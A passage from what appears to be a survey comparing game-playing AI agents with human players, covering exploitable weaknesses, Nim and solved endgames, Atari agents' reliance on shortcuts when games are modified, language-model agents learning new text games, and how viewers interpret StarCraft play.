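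More self-play can make an agent stronger without removing this kind of weakness. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, with about a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. They report no public trial of Rerun, so it's unknown whether players could have beaten it too by avoiding fights.

OpenAI retired its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, from competition in 2019. Later work, such as the Generals.io agent, has trained strong agents with much less computing power, and some researchers have used StarCraft agents to study how people interpret a program's play. Pokémon battles have since shown more clearly how an agent can beat an expert and still be easy to exploit. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), an agent restricted to one team won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players learned to beat it after enough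 games. Exploiters trained against the paper's best agents won nearly every game after three million training steps. A similar exploiter trained against OpenAI Five might have found an easier way to win than the public did in four days of play.

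## Nim and solved Go endgames: learned play checked against perfect play

Most of the move-by-move comparisons so far evaluated moves with KataGo or AlphaZero, and either engine can be wrong. In a solved game, a mathematical proof or an exhaustive computer search has established which moves win, so researchers can count an agent's errors exactly. Nim is completely solved, while chess and Go are solved only for some endgames.

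### Nim and its winning rule

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Both players have the same moves available in every position, which makes Nim an impartial game. Chess isn't impartial, because each player can move only their own pieces.

Charles Bouton published the winning rule in 1901. It starts by writing the heap sizes in binary. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

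| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 under each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 under the others. The result of this operation, called exclusive-or, is the nim-sum, here 010 in binary, or 2. Whenever the nim-sum is not 0, the player to move can force a win by making it 0. Here only the twos column has an odd number of ones, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. Changing that 1 to 0 turns 011 into 001, so the winning move reduces the heap of 3 to 1.

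The opponent must then change one heap, which changes the number of ones in at least one column from even to odd and makes the nim-sum nonzero again. The first player can always restore it to 0 by changing a heap that has a one in the leftmost odd column, since this always makes the heap smaller. The empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so the player who keeps restoring it takes the last counter. A person can follow this procedure by hand for any number of heaps.

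### An AlphaZero-style program at Nim

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program on Nim with AlphaZero's cycle of self-play and tree search. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The next board added a heap of 11, and the largest also added a heap of 13. Their network read the counters one after another, as a string.

Over 500 rounds of training, the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions climbed quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven it stalled after about 420 rounds. The network's first choice of move was much better than a random choice with five heaps, but hardly better with seven. The value estimate also got worse as the board grew:

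| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Positions the value estimate got right | Score for always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from Bouton's rule. Only positions with a nim-sum of 0 are lost for the player to move, and these are rare. A network that rated every position as won would therefore have done at least as well as Zhou and Riis's network on all three boards, although they treat 50% as the level of guessing. (This assumes they counted all positions equally, since they don't mention any adjustment.) The 90% with five heaps is poor evidence that the network had learned much about which positions are won. The results for move choice are more reliable, because a network that always gave the same answer would not be right in most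 positions.

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it wins from the standard starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. Taking the whole heap of 2 wins, and after that neither player has a real choice. A program that memorised only this move would be a champion, but it might choose the wrong move if there were 97 heaps of 1 instead, where the right move is to take only one counter from the heap of 2. KataGo is a champion in roughly this sense, and the ring shows that it isn't an expert.

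### What search added

Search corrected the network's choice of move in some Nim positions but not in others. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the four moves the network rated highest all lose, but it gave the top one a probability of only 47%. By 65,536 visits, the search had switched to the only winning move, removing the heap of 10.

With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 counters from the 9. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 instead. Judging by the published visit shares, the search had tried the winning move once after 65,536 visits and about nine times after 4.2 million. The search soon returns to a move that looks good on its first visit, so the network had probably also misjudged the position after the winning move.

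At the start of the seven-heap game, the network gave every move nearly the same probability and every resulting position a value near 0. The search had almost nothing to guide it. Three moves win there: cutting 9 to 6, 11 to 4 or 13 to 2. After more than four million visits, the last two had each received only about 1%. (The paper misprints the first as taking seven counters; the correct number is three.)

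Zhou and Riis also gave Leela Chess Zero a chess position constructed to work like a small game of Nim. Its policy assigned 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move, but because its value estimate was right, the search corrected the choice within a few visits.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Nim's difficulty is easiest to see when every heap holds a single counter. The player to move then wins if the number of heaps is odd, so the winner depends only on that number's parity. Suppose there are twenty places, each equally likely to hold a counter or be empty. Someone who sees nineteen of them still has only a 50% chance of naming the winner, because the twentieth determines whether the total is odd or even.

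A network that handles nineteen places correctly and ignores the last is therefore right half the time, as is one that ignores all twenty. Training improves a network through small changes that reduce its error, but here learning only some of the places doesn't reduce it. Larger heaps cause the same trouble. If one heap is hidden, the position is lost only when that heap is one particular size, and seeing the others doesn't make that size any more likely. In chess, being a rook ahead usually helps wherever the other pieces are, so a network can reduce its error by learning one pattern at a time.

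Self-play makes this worse because it labels positions with the results of flawed games. If a player blunders in a winning position and loses, the network learns to rate that position as bad. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which networks learning parity did no better than guessing when a modest share of the labels were wrong.

Two further tests checked whether the network was at fault. The first replaced it with a lookup table, which stores a separate policy and value for each position. With five heaps, the table chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play and search had therefore produced usable training data on this board, and the network had failed to learn from it. But a table learns nothing about positions it hasn't visited, so it would be useless with fifty heaps.

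In the other test, each player had their own heaps. The best strategy in that game is to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds. The result is weaker evidence about parity because the new game is easier in almost every respect, so it mainly shows that the program worked.

Zhou and Riis tried only one type of network and say they did not aim to prove the task impossible. Queen Mary University of London announced in March 2026, in *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, that a later version of their paper had appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*.

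### The method and the presentation

*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024), the first version of a follow-up paper, says the Nim results caused some controversy. The rewritten version, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), tests whether presenting the position differently helps. The boards had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with heap sizes written in binary. Riis trained the network on a million positions with every winning move correctly labelled, rather than through self-play.

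The network chose a winning move about 8% of the time when it saw only the current position, but eventually did so more than 99.99% of the time when it also saw the position before the opponent's last move.

The earlier example shows why this helps. After the winning move, the heaps are 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 0. Suppose the opponent cuts the 5 to 3. The exclusive-or of 5 and 3 is 6, which is also the nim-sum of the new position. The network can therefore get the nim-sum by comparing the two sizes of one heap, without combining all the heaps. It then has to find a heap it can cut so that the exclusive-or of the old and new sizes is also 6, and cutting the 4 to 2 does this.

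The trick works only if the opponent moved from a position with a nim-sum of 0. It helps a player keep a won game, but not find the first winning move. The result comes from a single training run, and Riis leaves self-play with this extra information for later work.

Riis also proves that a restricted class of shallow networks can't calculate parity for arbitrarily many heaps. The networks in the experiments fall outside that class, so the proof doesn't explain their failure. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece and keeps a memory. Such a network could in principle update a running nim-sum, but theirs didn't learn the rule, so being able to represent a solution doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it.

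Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried both kinds of help in other solved games. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. Chomp is impartial, but Connect Four is not. The researchers compared standard AlphaZero-style training with a version that saw the last three positions, and with another that also learned from a perfect solver's moves. The table shows how often each program's moves matched the solver's in 60 games of self-play:

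| Training | Chomp, 9 by 10 | Chomp, 10 by 11 | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61% | 47% | 79% |
| Last three positions | 48% | 46% | not tested |
| Solver's moves added | 95% | 100% | 85% |

The Connect Four solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves that didn't match may still have been winning moves. Even so, all 60 Connect Four games contained at least one mistake, whatever the training. The program that scored perfectly in Chomp matched the solver in only 29 of 35 random positions on the same board, so it too was closer to a champion than to an expert.

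Wrong labels were common in Connect Four. With standard training, the player to move won 14% of theoretically lost positions.

These experiments suggest that the limit comes partly from how positions are presented and partly from the training method. In Nim, perfect labels achieved little until the network could see the previous position. In Chomp, earlier positions didn't help, but the solver's labels did. One explanation is that a move in Chomp removes a whole block of squares, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal a simple number to cancel. Presentation is part of the difficulty when a different one would shorten the calculation, as it does in Nim. The rest comes from having to learn an exact rule from the results of flawed self-play games. In a game that nobody has solved, there are no solver's labels to correct this.

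### KataGo against an exact solver

KataGo is far better trained than any of these programs, and late Go endgames allow an exact test of its play. By that stage, safe stones often divide the board into small areas that don't affect each other. A solver can calculate each area's value and combine the values exactly, using the same branch of mathematics that explains Nim. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to check KataGo's moves.

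They started with 22 puzzles from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each, and wins by half a point with perfect play. A second set kept the same local values but separated the areas more clearly. The other two sets contained later positions from perfectly played games and simplified versions of one puzzle. Husna and Müller tried a small, weak KataGo network and a large, strong one, and counted how often each chose a winning or otherwise optimal move:

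| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| 22 separated puzzles | 36% | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 371 simplified positions | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have only one or two. A larger network and some search both helped. But as Husna and Müller raised the search limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then began to fall.

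In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. In another, it gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, although one of them wins by force. More search is therefore not a reliable way to check KataGo's advice in these positions.

The mistakes often involved long corridors, narrow strips of territory whose values differ only slightly. KataGo tended to prefer a simple capture worth a little less, and that small difference decides every one of these puzzles because the margin is half a point. KataGo may have this preference because its training rewards whatever usually wins, and such a small difference rarely decides a game of self-play.

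Husna and Müller also had the strong network play whole endgames against the solver, with 500 visits per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games that started from the perfect-game positions, while a perfect player would have kept it in all of them. But the original puzzles were composed to be difficult, and most real games aren't decided by half a point. The study included no human players, so it doesn't show whether a professional would have done better.

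### Chess endgame tablebases

For chess positions with up to seven pieces, databases called tablebases give the result of every move under perfect play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with tablebases for three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

The test covered 4.7 million positions from the endgame where each side has a king and a pawn. Without search, a barely trained network made mistakes in 10% of them and a strong one in 0.44%. With a 400-visit search, the strong network made 423 mistakes, about one in 11,000 positions. In the endgame of queen against rook, the network without search made more mistakes at distances from checkmate with fewer positions. This fits the idea that rare positions are harder to learn, though Haque and colleagues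 did not count how often each kind appeared in training.

In chess too, a small search sometimes overruled a correct first choice. In one position, the search chose a drawing move until, after well over 2,000 visits, it was deep enough to confirm the win. Deeper search eventually returned to the correct move in every chess example that Haque and colleagues examined, whereas KataGo failed to solve some of the Go puzzles at every depth tried.

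Leela probably does better because these boards are nearly empty. King-and-pawn endings often depend on which player has to move at the wrong moment. This is a kind of parity, but it involves only a few pieces, so the network can learn the common cases as patterns and the search can often reach the end of the game. Nim with many heaps and Go endgames with many separate areas require the player to combine many small parts exactly.

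Without search, Leela's network sometimes gives up even easy wins. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, tested it on positions where White has a queen and rook against a single pawn. It gave up 1.1% of the wins, and in about half of those cases White was attacking the pawn. Sadmine and colleagues note that human players rarely miss the chance to capture such a pawn.

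### What the human player contributes

A person who plays Nim perfectly is using the rule Bouton proved. Nim is a poor test of human intuition against machine intuition because the person only had to be told the rule, while the learning program had to discover it. A fair comparison would give people the same boards without the rule and count how many worked it out. A short conventional program can also apply the rule perfectly, so the difficulty is in learning it from play, not in computing it.

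Without a proof, human experts can agree on a wrong answer for a long time. Go players had analysed the 7 by 7 board for decades, and most agreed that Black wins by 9 points under Japanese rules. KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes how analysis with KataGo in 2020 found a cut for White that earlier work had missed, which reduces the margin to 8, although that result is also unproven. KataGo also evaluated some variations incorrectly, and a systematic search of the opening corrected those errors.

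## Atari and unfamiliar games: what happens when the task changes

Most video games have no known perfect strategy to check an agent against, but researchers can change a game slightly after training and see whether the agent can still play it. They have done this most thoroughly with 1980s games for the Atari 2600 console, such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Plaat describes the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned in 2013 to choose joystick actions directly from screen pixels.

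### The human-normalised score

Atari games use very different scales. A good result is 19 in Pong and over 10,000 in Kangaroo. To compare agents across games, researchers use the human-normalised score

(A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's average score, R is the score from random actions, and H is the score of professional game testers. An agent that plays at random gets 0, and one that matches the testers gets 1. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the testers scored 14.6, so a DQN agent that averages 19 gets 39.7 / 35.3, or about 1.12. In Breakout, where the testers scored 30.5, an agent that averages 391 gets 13.5.

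By 2020, an agent called Agent57 had beaten the human reference score on all 57 Atari games in the benchmark. The reference scores came from human testers, who weren't necessarily the best players in the world. Agent57 was also tested on the same games it had trained on, so its scores don't show how well it would play a changed version.

### Pong with a lazy opponent

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested trained agents on modified games, most of them easier than the originals. Failure at an easier version suggests that the agent had learned something other than the skill the game seems to require, whereas failure at a harder version may only mean that the game had become too hard for it.

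Pong, a simple version of table tennis, is the clearest example. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height usually matches the ball's. An agent can return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The paddle's height is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but stops working when the task changes. Parity in Nim was hard to learn because no partial cue helped, whereas in Pong the wrong cue works so well that training does little to teach the agent the right one.

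In a modified version of Pong, the researchers made the opponent's paddle stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball moved as before, and the opponent should have been easier to beat, but DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15, where −21 is the worst possible. In earlier experiments, hiding the opponent had also left agents unable to catch the ball.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, had already tried the lazy opponent on PPO, another widely used learning algorithm. Their agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, but an agent trained on the changed game from the start reached 18.1, so the changed game was no harder to learn. They also warn against judging an agent by an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that influenced its choice. In Pong the map highlights the ball and both paddles, so an observer would probably conclude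 that the agent was tracking the ball.

### Seventeen games

The main study used the same method on 17 games, with one to four changes each. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers overwrote values in the console's memory, such as an object's colour or position. They tested six agents that learn from pixels: DQN, PPO, IMPALA, C51 and two later variants of DQN. Each had trained for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes, with those of ordinary people for comparison:

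| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player's character turns red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stop moving | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
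| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic. When the researchers stopped all the cars, the C51 agent went from 32 crossings to none, while IMPALA went from 33 to 35. C51 may have learned to wait for each car to pass, in which case it would wait forever in front of a stopped one.

IMPALA was the most robust of the six. It lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, but its average on the changed games stayed above the human reference because its remaining good scores were so high. In Star Gunner, for example, it scored 171,169 after the researchers removed the mountains, while the human reference is 10,250. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for IMPALA's robustness, including how it collects experience and its smoother policy updates, but they didn't test them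 separately.

Another group of agents received information about objects instead of raw pixels. SCoBots, which choose actions by reasoning about objects and their relations, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Changes of colour had little effect on the object-based agents. A version of PPO that received only the objects' positions scored 94 in Boxing and still scored 80 when its character turned red, while ordinary PPO fell from 99 to −1. But changes to the gameplay caused large drops for object-based agents too, and none of them scored any points in Kangaroo without enemies.

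A shortcut probably explains only part of the Kangaroo result. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. Punching monkeys earns points, and agents learn to do that instead of rescuing the joey. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe, but it also removes the agents' main source of points, so the game becomes easier only for a player who has already guessed that the goal is to reach the joey. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on the version without enemies, it still scored 0 because it never reached the joey and so never received a reward to learn from.

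### The people who played

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to check that the changes made the games easier. Of the 160 who took part, they kept 128, leaving out those who didn't finish, had stopped playing or had technical problems. The players were aged 18 to 73. Each was assigned one of 15 games, practised it for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a changed version for 15. They could earn a bonus for high scores.

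People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars chased the player constantly but robberies were worth more, so the change was not a plain simplification. All the pixel-based agents tested on this version scored 0. In Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell by about a third in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer existed. If the second explanation is right, people had relied on a shortcut too.

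The researchers measured each change after subtracting the score of random play:

change = (B − A) / |A|

A is the margin over random play in the original game, and B is the same margin in the changed game. In Pong, DQN's margin fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86%. People's margin rose by 55%, but that was only three points, from 5.4 to 8.4, and they still lost badly. Their score on the changed game was barely better than DQN's, and IMPALA scored much higher than they did on both versions. In Ms. Pac-Man's new maze, one of the DQN variants still scored twice as much as the average person. The study therefore shows that people kept the skill they had, but not that they generally played the changed games better than the agents.

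These people were beginners, averaging 997 points in Ms. Pac-Man, where the professional testers scored 6,952. An expert who has memorised routes and timings over hundreds of hours could lose more points when the game changes than someone who learned it half an hour ago. Testing experts on the changed games would show how much of the difference comes from being human and how much from being a beginner.

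The order of play also favoured the people, because they all played the changed version last. They were still learning the game and had 15 minutes to adjust to the change, while the agents' parameters stayed fixed. A control group that played the original game twice would have shown how much people improve by continuing to play. Still, practice can hardly explain a fivefold rise in Frostbite, and it doesn't explain the agents' collapse.

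Most of the agents use algorithms published between 2015 and 2020, though one DQN variant dates from 2025. The tests didn't include Agent57, which beat the human reference in every game, so the results don't show whether it would have failed in the same way. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster set of Atari-style games, describes Atari as "far from being solved" because agents rely on narrow visual cues. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes changed versions of games in its tests of agents trained on 13 Atari games.

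### What people know before they start

People can understand a new game within minutes partly because they recognise what is on the screen. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps by hiding the clues one kind at a time. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. The researchers gave no instructions beyond the controls and asked people to finish quickly. The layout and the shortest route stayed the same in the versions below, and a different group of 120 people played each one:

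| Version | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All of these clues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

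In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when both were plain blocks. Hiding which things were objects hurt players more than hiding what the objects meant. Players can still investigate a coloured block without knowing its meaning, but they can't tell where to begin when the whole screen is filled with blocks. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay.

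The longer times could simply mean that the altered screens were harder to see, so the researchers tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent received an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. Hiding the meaning of objects, or the objects themselves, did not significantly affect its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because a convolutional network processes the same pattern in the same way wherever it appears. People who played this smaller game needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with altered ones, while the agent needed about 4 million in both cases.

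Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues built a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players used the princess as a shortcut, much as DQN used the opponent's paddle, but they had learned this shortcut from other games and stories.

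### Learning the rules as a theory

A player who works out the rules can use them to plan for new situations. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent Frostbite player could switch to a new goal with little or no further learning, because that player can plan with a model of the game. An agent like DQN learns which actions lead to reward without learning a separate model of what those actions do.

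Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent, EMPA, that learns a game's rules explicitly. A theory in EMPA states how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 10³⁷ possible theories. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

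P(theory | observations) ∝ P(observations | theory) × P(theory)

All theories start out equally likely. Suppose a red block moves one square to the right three times in a row. If red blocks always move right, the probability of seeing this is 1. If they are equally likely to stay still or move in any of four directions, it is (1/5)³, or 0.008. The first theory is now 125 times as likely as the second.

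EMPA then looks for the observations it still needs. If it has never touched a blue block, it plans a route to one, even when the route is long and earns no points. To win, it uses its most likely theory to simulate possible actions and breaks the goal into steps, such as fetching a key before going to the door. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly on many games.

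The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They drew every object as a coloured block and gave each player different colours, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken)

Efficiency here is the share of levels finished multiplied by the number of levels finished per action, so someone who finishes four of five levels in 800 actions scores 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.004. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth of people's and ten times theirs on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a later version of DQN, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient on 22.

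The same DQN variant also struggled when the layout changed. In one game, the player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. The agent won the first four levels within 20,000 actions but failed the fifth even after a million, because the obstacles were slightly different. People and EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 actions.

EMPA had large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and its possible theories were written in the same language as the games, so it could always express something close to the right answer. Tsividis and colleagues say it's an open question whether the approach would work in games that fit its assumptions less well. They also don't present Double DQN as a serious model of human learning, since people usually finished these games while Double DQN was still exploring at random. The experiment is good evidence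 that knowledge about objects and causes can produce human-like learning speed, but weaker evidence about how an agent could acquire that knowledge by itself.

### People and language models in new games

Large language models start with a great deal of general knowledge, learned from huge amounts of text. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents based on these models learn unfamiliar games. They designed 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Agents had three separate trials at each game. In each trial, they played the game five or ten times in a row and could carry notes or records from one attempt to the next. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game through the same interface.

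Each score below is a percentage of a reference score for that game, usually the highest possible. OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a language model use tools and keep files. The last column compares a player's later attempts with the earlier ones.

| Player | Highest score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
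| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The best students reached the highest scores, but this comparison favours them. Li and colleagues chose the best of more than 20 people in each game, while each agent's score is the average of its highest scores from three trials. The best of 20 players will usually beat the average of three trials even if all the players and agents are equally good. The average student scored below every agent setup except GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode. On these games, the strongest agents therefore learned much better than a typical student and came close to the best ones.

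The top three students in each game seemed more willing than agents to change their approach. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the similarity between successive action sequences averaged 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for agents using Claude Opus 5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence that people recover better from failure is weak. After a score had dropped, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. A gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if the cases were independent, which they weren't. Choosing students for their high scores also favours people who set new bests.

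In the game GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. After one failed combination, an agent decided never to combine gems of that level again and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. The best student did better in this game. In RedEye, where players gather clues and then rescue passengers in the right order, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best student.

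Agents also did better than the students in Model Auditor, where the player tests a machine to work out its hidden rules. The agents wrote programs to fit and check possible rules, while the students weren't allowed to use code, which probably explains part of the difference. The two best students also nearly stopped testing the machine after the third attempt.

An agent can carry out a long plan without having made a good one. In Haunted Inn, an agent had information about which rooms each guest couldn't stay in, but it filled the rooms one at a time and left the last guest without a safe room. On the next attempt, it reserved rooms in advance.

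Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, looked at how players' choices change with practice. They used Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a game about trapping a cat with walls. Each game has a tempting beginner's move, such as flipping as many discs as possible in Othello, which often leaves the player with fewer good moves later. One of their measures is

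trap avoidance = trap positions where the player chose a better move / all trap positions

In a trap position, the tempting move is much worse than the best one. The 32 people in the study played at least 11 games each and generally learned to resist the tempting moves. All 12 players of Four in a Row chose the solver's best move more often by the end. Four designs of language-model agent played 128 games, but their improvements were erratic and often disappeared. They sometimes wrote down a sensible principle and then failed to apply it, or miscalculated where a piece would land.

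These results look less favourable to agents than those of Li and colleagues, partly because the agents differed. Two of the four designs, EvoTest and ReasoningBank, appear in both studies. In Learn2Play Bench, Claude Opus 5 improved by 9.4 points with EvoTest and 12.3 with ReasoningBank, but by 21.3 with OpenCode, which lets the model decide when to review its records or check a plan. Guo and colleagues' findings may therefore not apply to more flexible designs.

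Neither study tested agents trained by reinforcement learning on a single game. A DQN agent changes its parameters over millions of actions until it plays one game well. The language-model agents kept the same parameters and learned only by adding to the text they could consult, which in Learn2Play Bench they did over a few attempts. Guo and colleagues left out agents trained on the games for this reason, noting that such agents often become far better than ordinary players. A language-model agent's erratic play at Othello is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning would fail there, and a good result in Learn2Play Bench doesn't suggest that DQN could learn to watch the ball in a few games of Pong.

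Language-model agents can still rely on shortcuts. In Poisoner, a player chooses dishes for a king and has to learn his tastes, which stay the same while the menu changes. In one trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, even though the king sometimes rejected it. Claude Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and found dishes with those features on new menus. Li and colleagues also compared how fast agents learned ten games when details like these changed between attempts and when they didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when its details changed. The difference was much smaller for Claude Opus 5, which improved by 4.1 points when the game stayed the same and by 3.5 when its details changed.

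## Strategy video games: how people work out what an agent is doing

Researchers changed the game of Pong and watched an agent fail, which showed that it had relied on its opponent's paddle. People who only watch an agent play have to work out what it is doing from its actions and any explanation they get. They may feel that they understand the agent, be able to predict its next action, or be able to spot where it will fail, but none of these guarantees the others. For example, a viewer who assumes that the Pong agent follows the ball will find its play sensible and predict most of its moves, but won't expect it to fail when the opponent's paddle stops.

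A group at Oregon State University has run a series of studies on how people interpret play in strategy video games.

### Watching a StarCraft replay

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues showed a 16-minute StarCraft II replay to ten pairs of people who knew the game. They told the pairs that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws. Both players were in fact human professionals, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough (this was before AlphaStar). The pairs could pause, rewind and look anywhere on the map. They discussed what they saw and wrote down every decision they thought critical to the result.

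Most participants believed the story. One said the player "must have been programmed to spam" (gamers' slang for repeating an action rapidly), but nobody had programmed it to do anything. A single remark is weak evidence, but it shows how easily someone can explain a machine's behaviour without knowing anything about the machine.

The pairs asked each other 202 questions. Of these, 148 were about what was happening, such as what a player was building, and only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, but the proportions were similar among the other eight. About half of the "why" questions came up when something surprised the viewers. People may therefore never ask about a flaw that looks like normal play.

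Viewers also overlooked events they considered important. The players built eight new bases during the game, and most pairs regarded new bases as critical because they provide the resources for larger armies. Only one pair wrote down all eight. When something distracted viewers from a new base, it was nearly always a fight or the prospect of one. Some pairs left out a base built 90 seconds into the game, when the game contained just 13 objects. They also stopped noting scouting once the fighting started, although the scouting continued. A missing note doesn't prove that a pair missed the event, but some participants said they had not noticed things until later.

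Professional commentators work out what players are doing while the game is live. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,024 explanations by 16 commentators, who worked in pairs on ten tournament games. More than half of the explanations covered what was happening, and over a third covered what could happen next. Only 33 explained why a player had or hadn't done something. The paper suggests that an expert audience may not need the reasons, or that commentators may lack the time to connect an earlier event to a present action. Commentators often implied a reason by stating a general rule, for example that a player facing a certain attack needs more fighters and so can build fewer workers.

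Even the professionals missed things. While one pair watched a fight, a second fight elsewhere destroyed a base, and the pair had to work out afterwards what had happened.

All these commentators were explaining human players, whose reasons they could often guess. If a professional sees an enemy aircraft and then builds air defences, the aircraft is probably the reason. An agent might build the same defences in every game, and a viewer could only tell by also watching games without enemy aircraft.

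### Highlighted inputs, predicted rewards and example games

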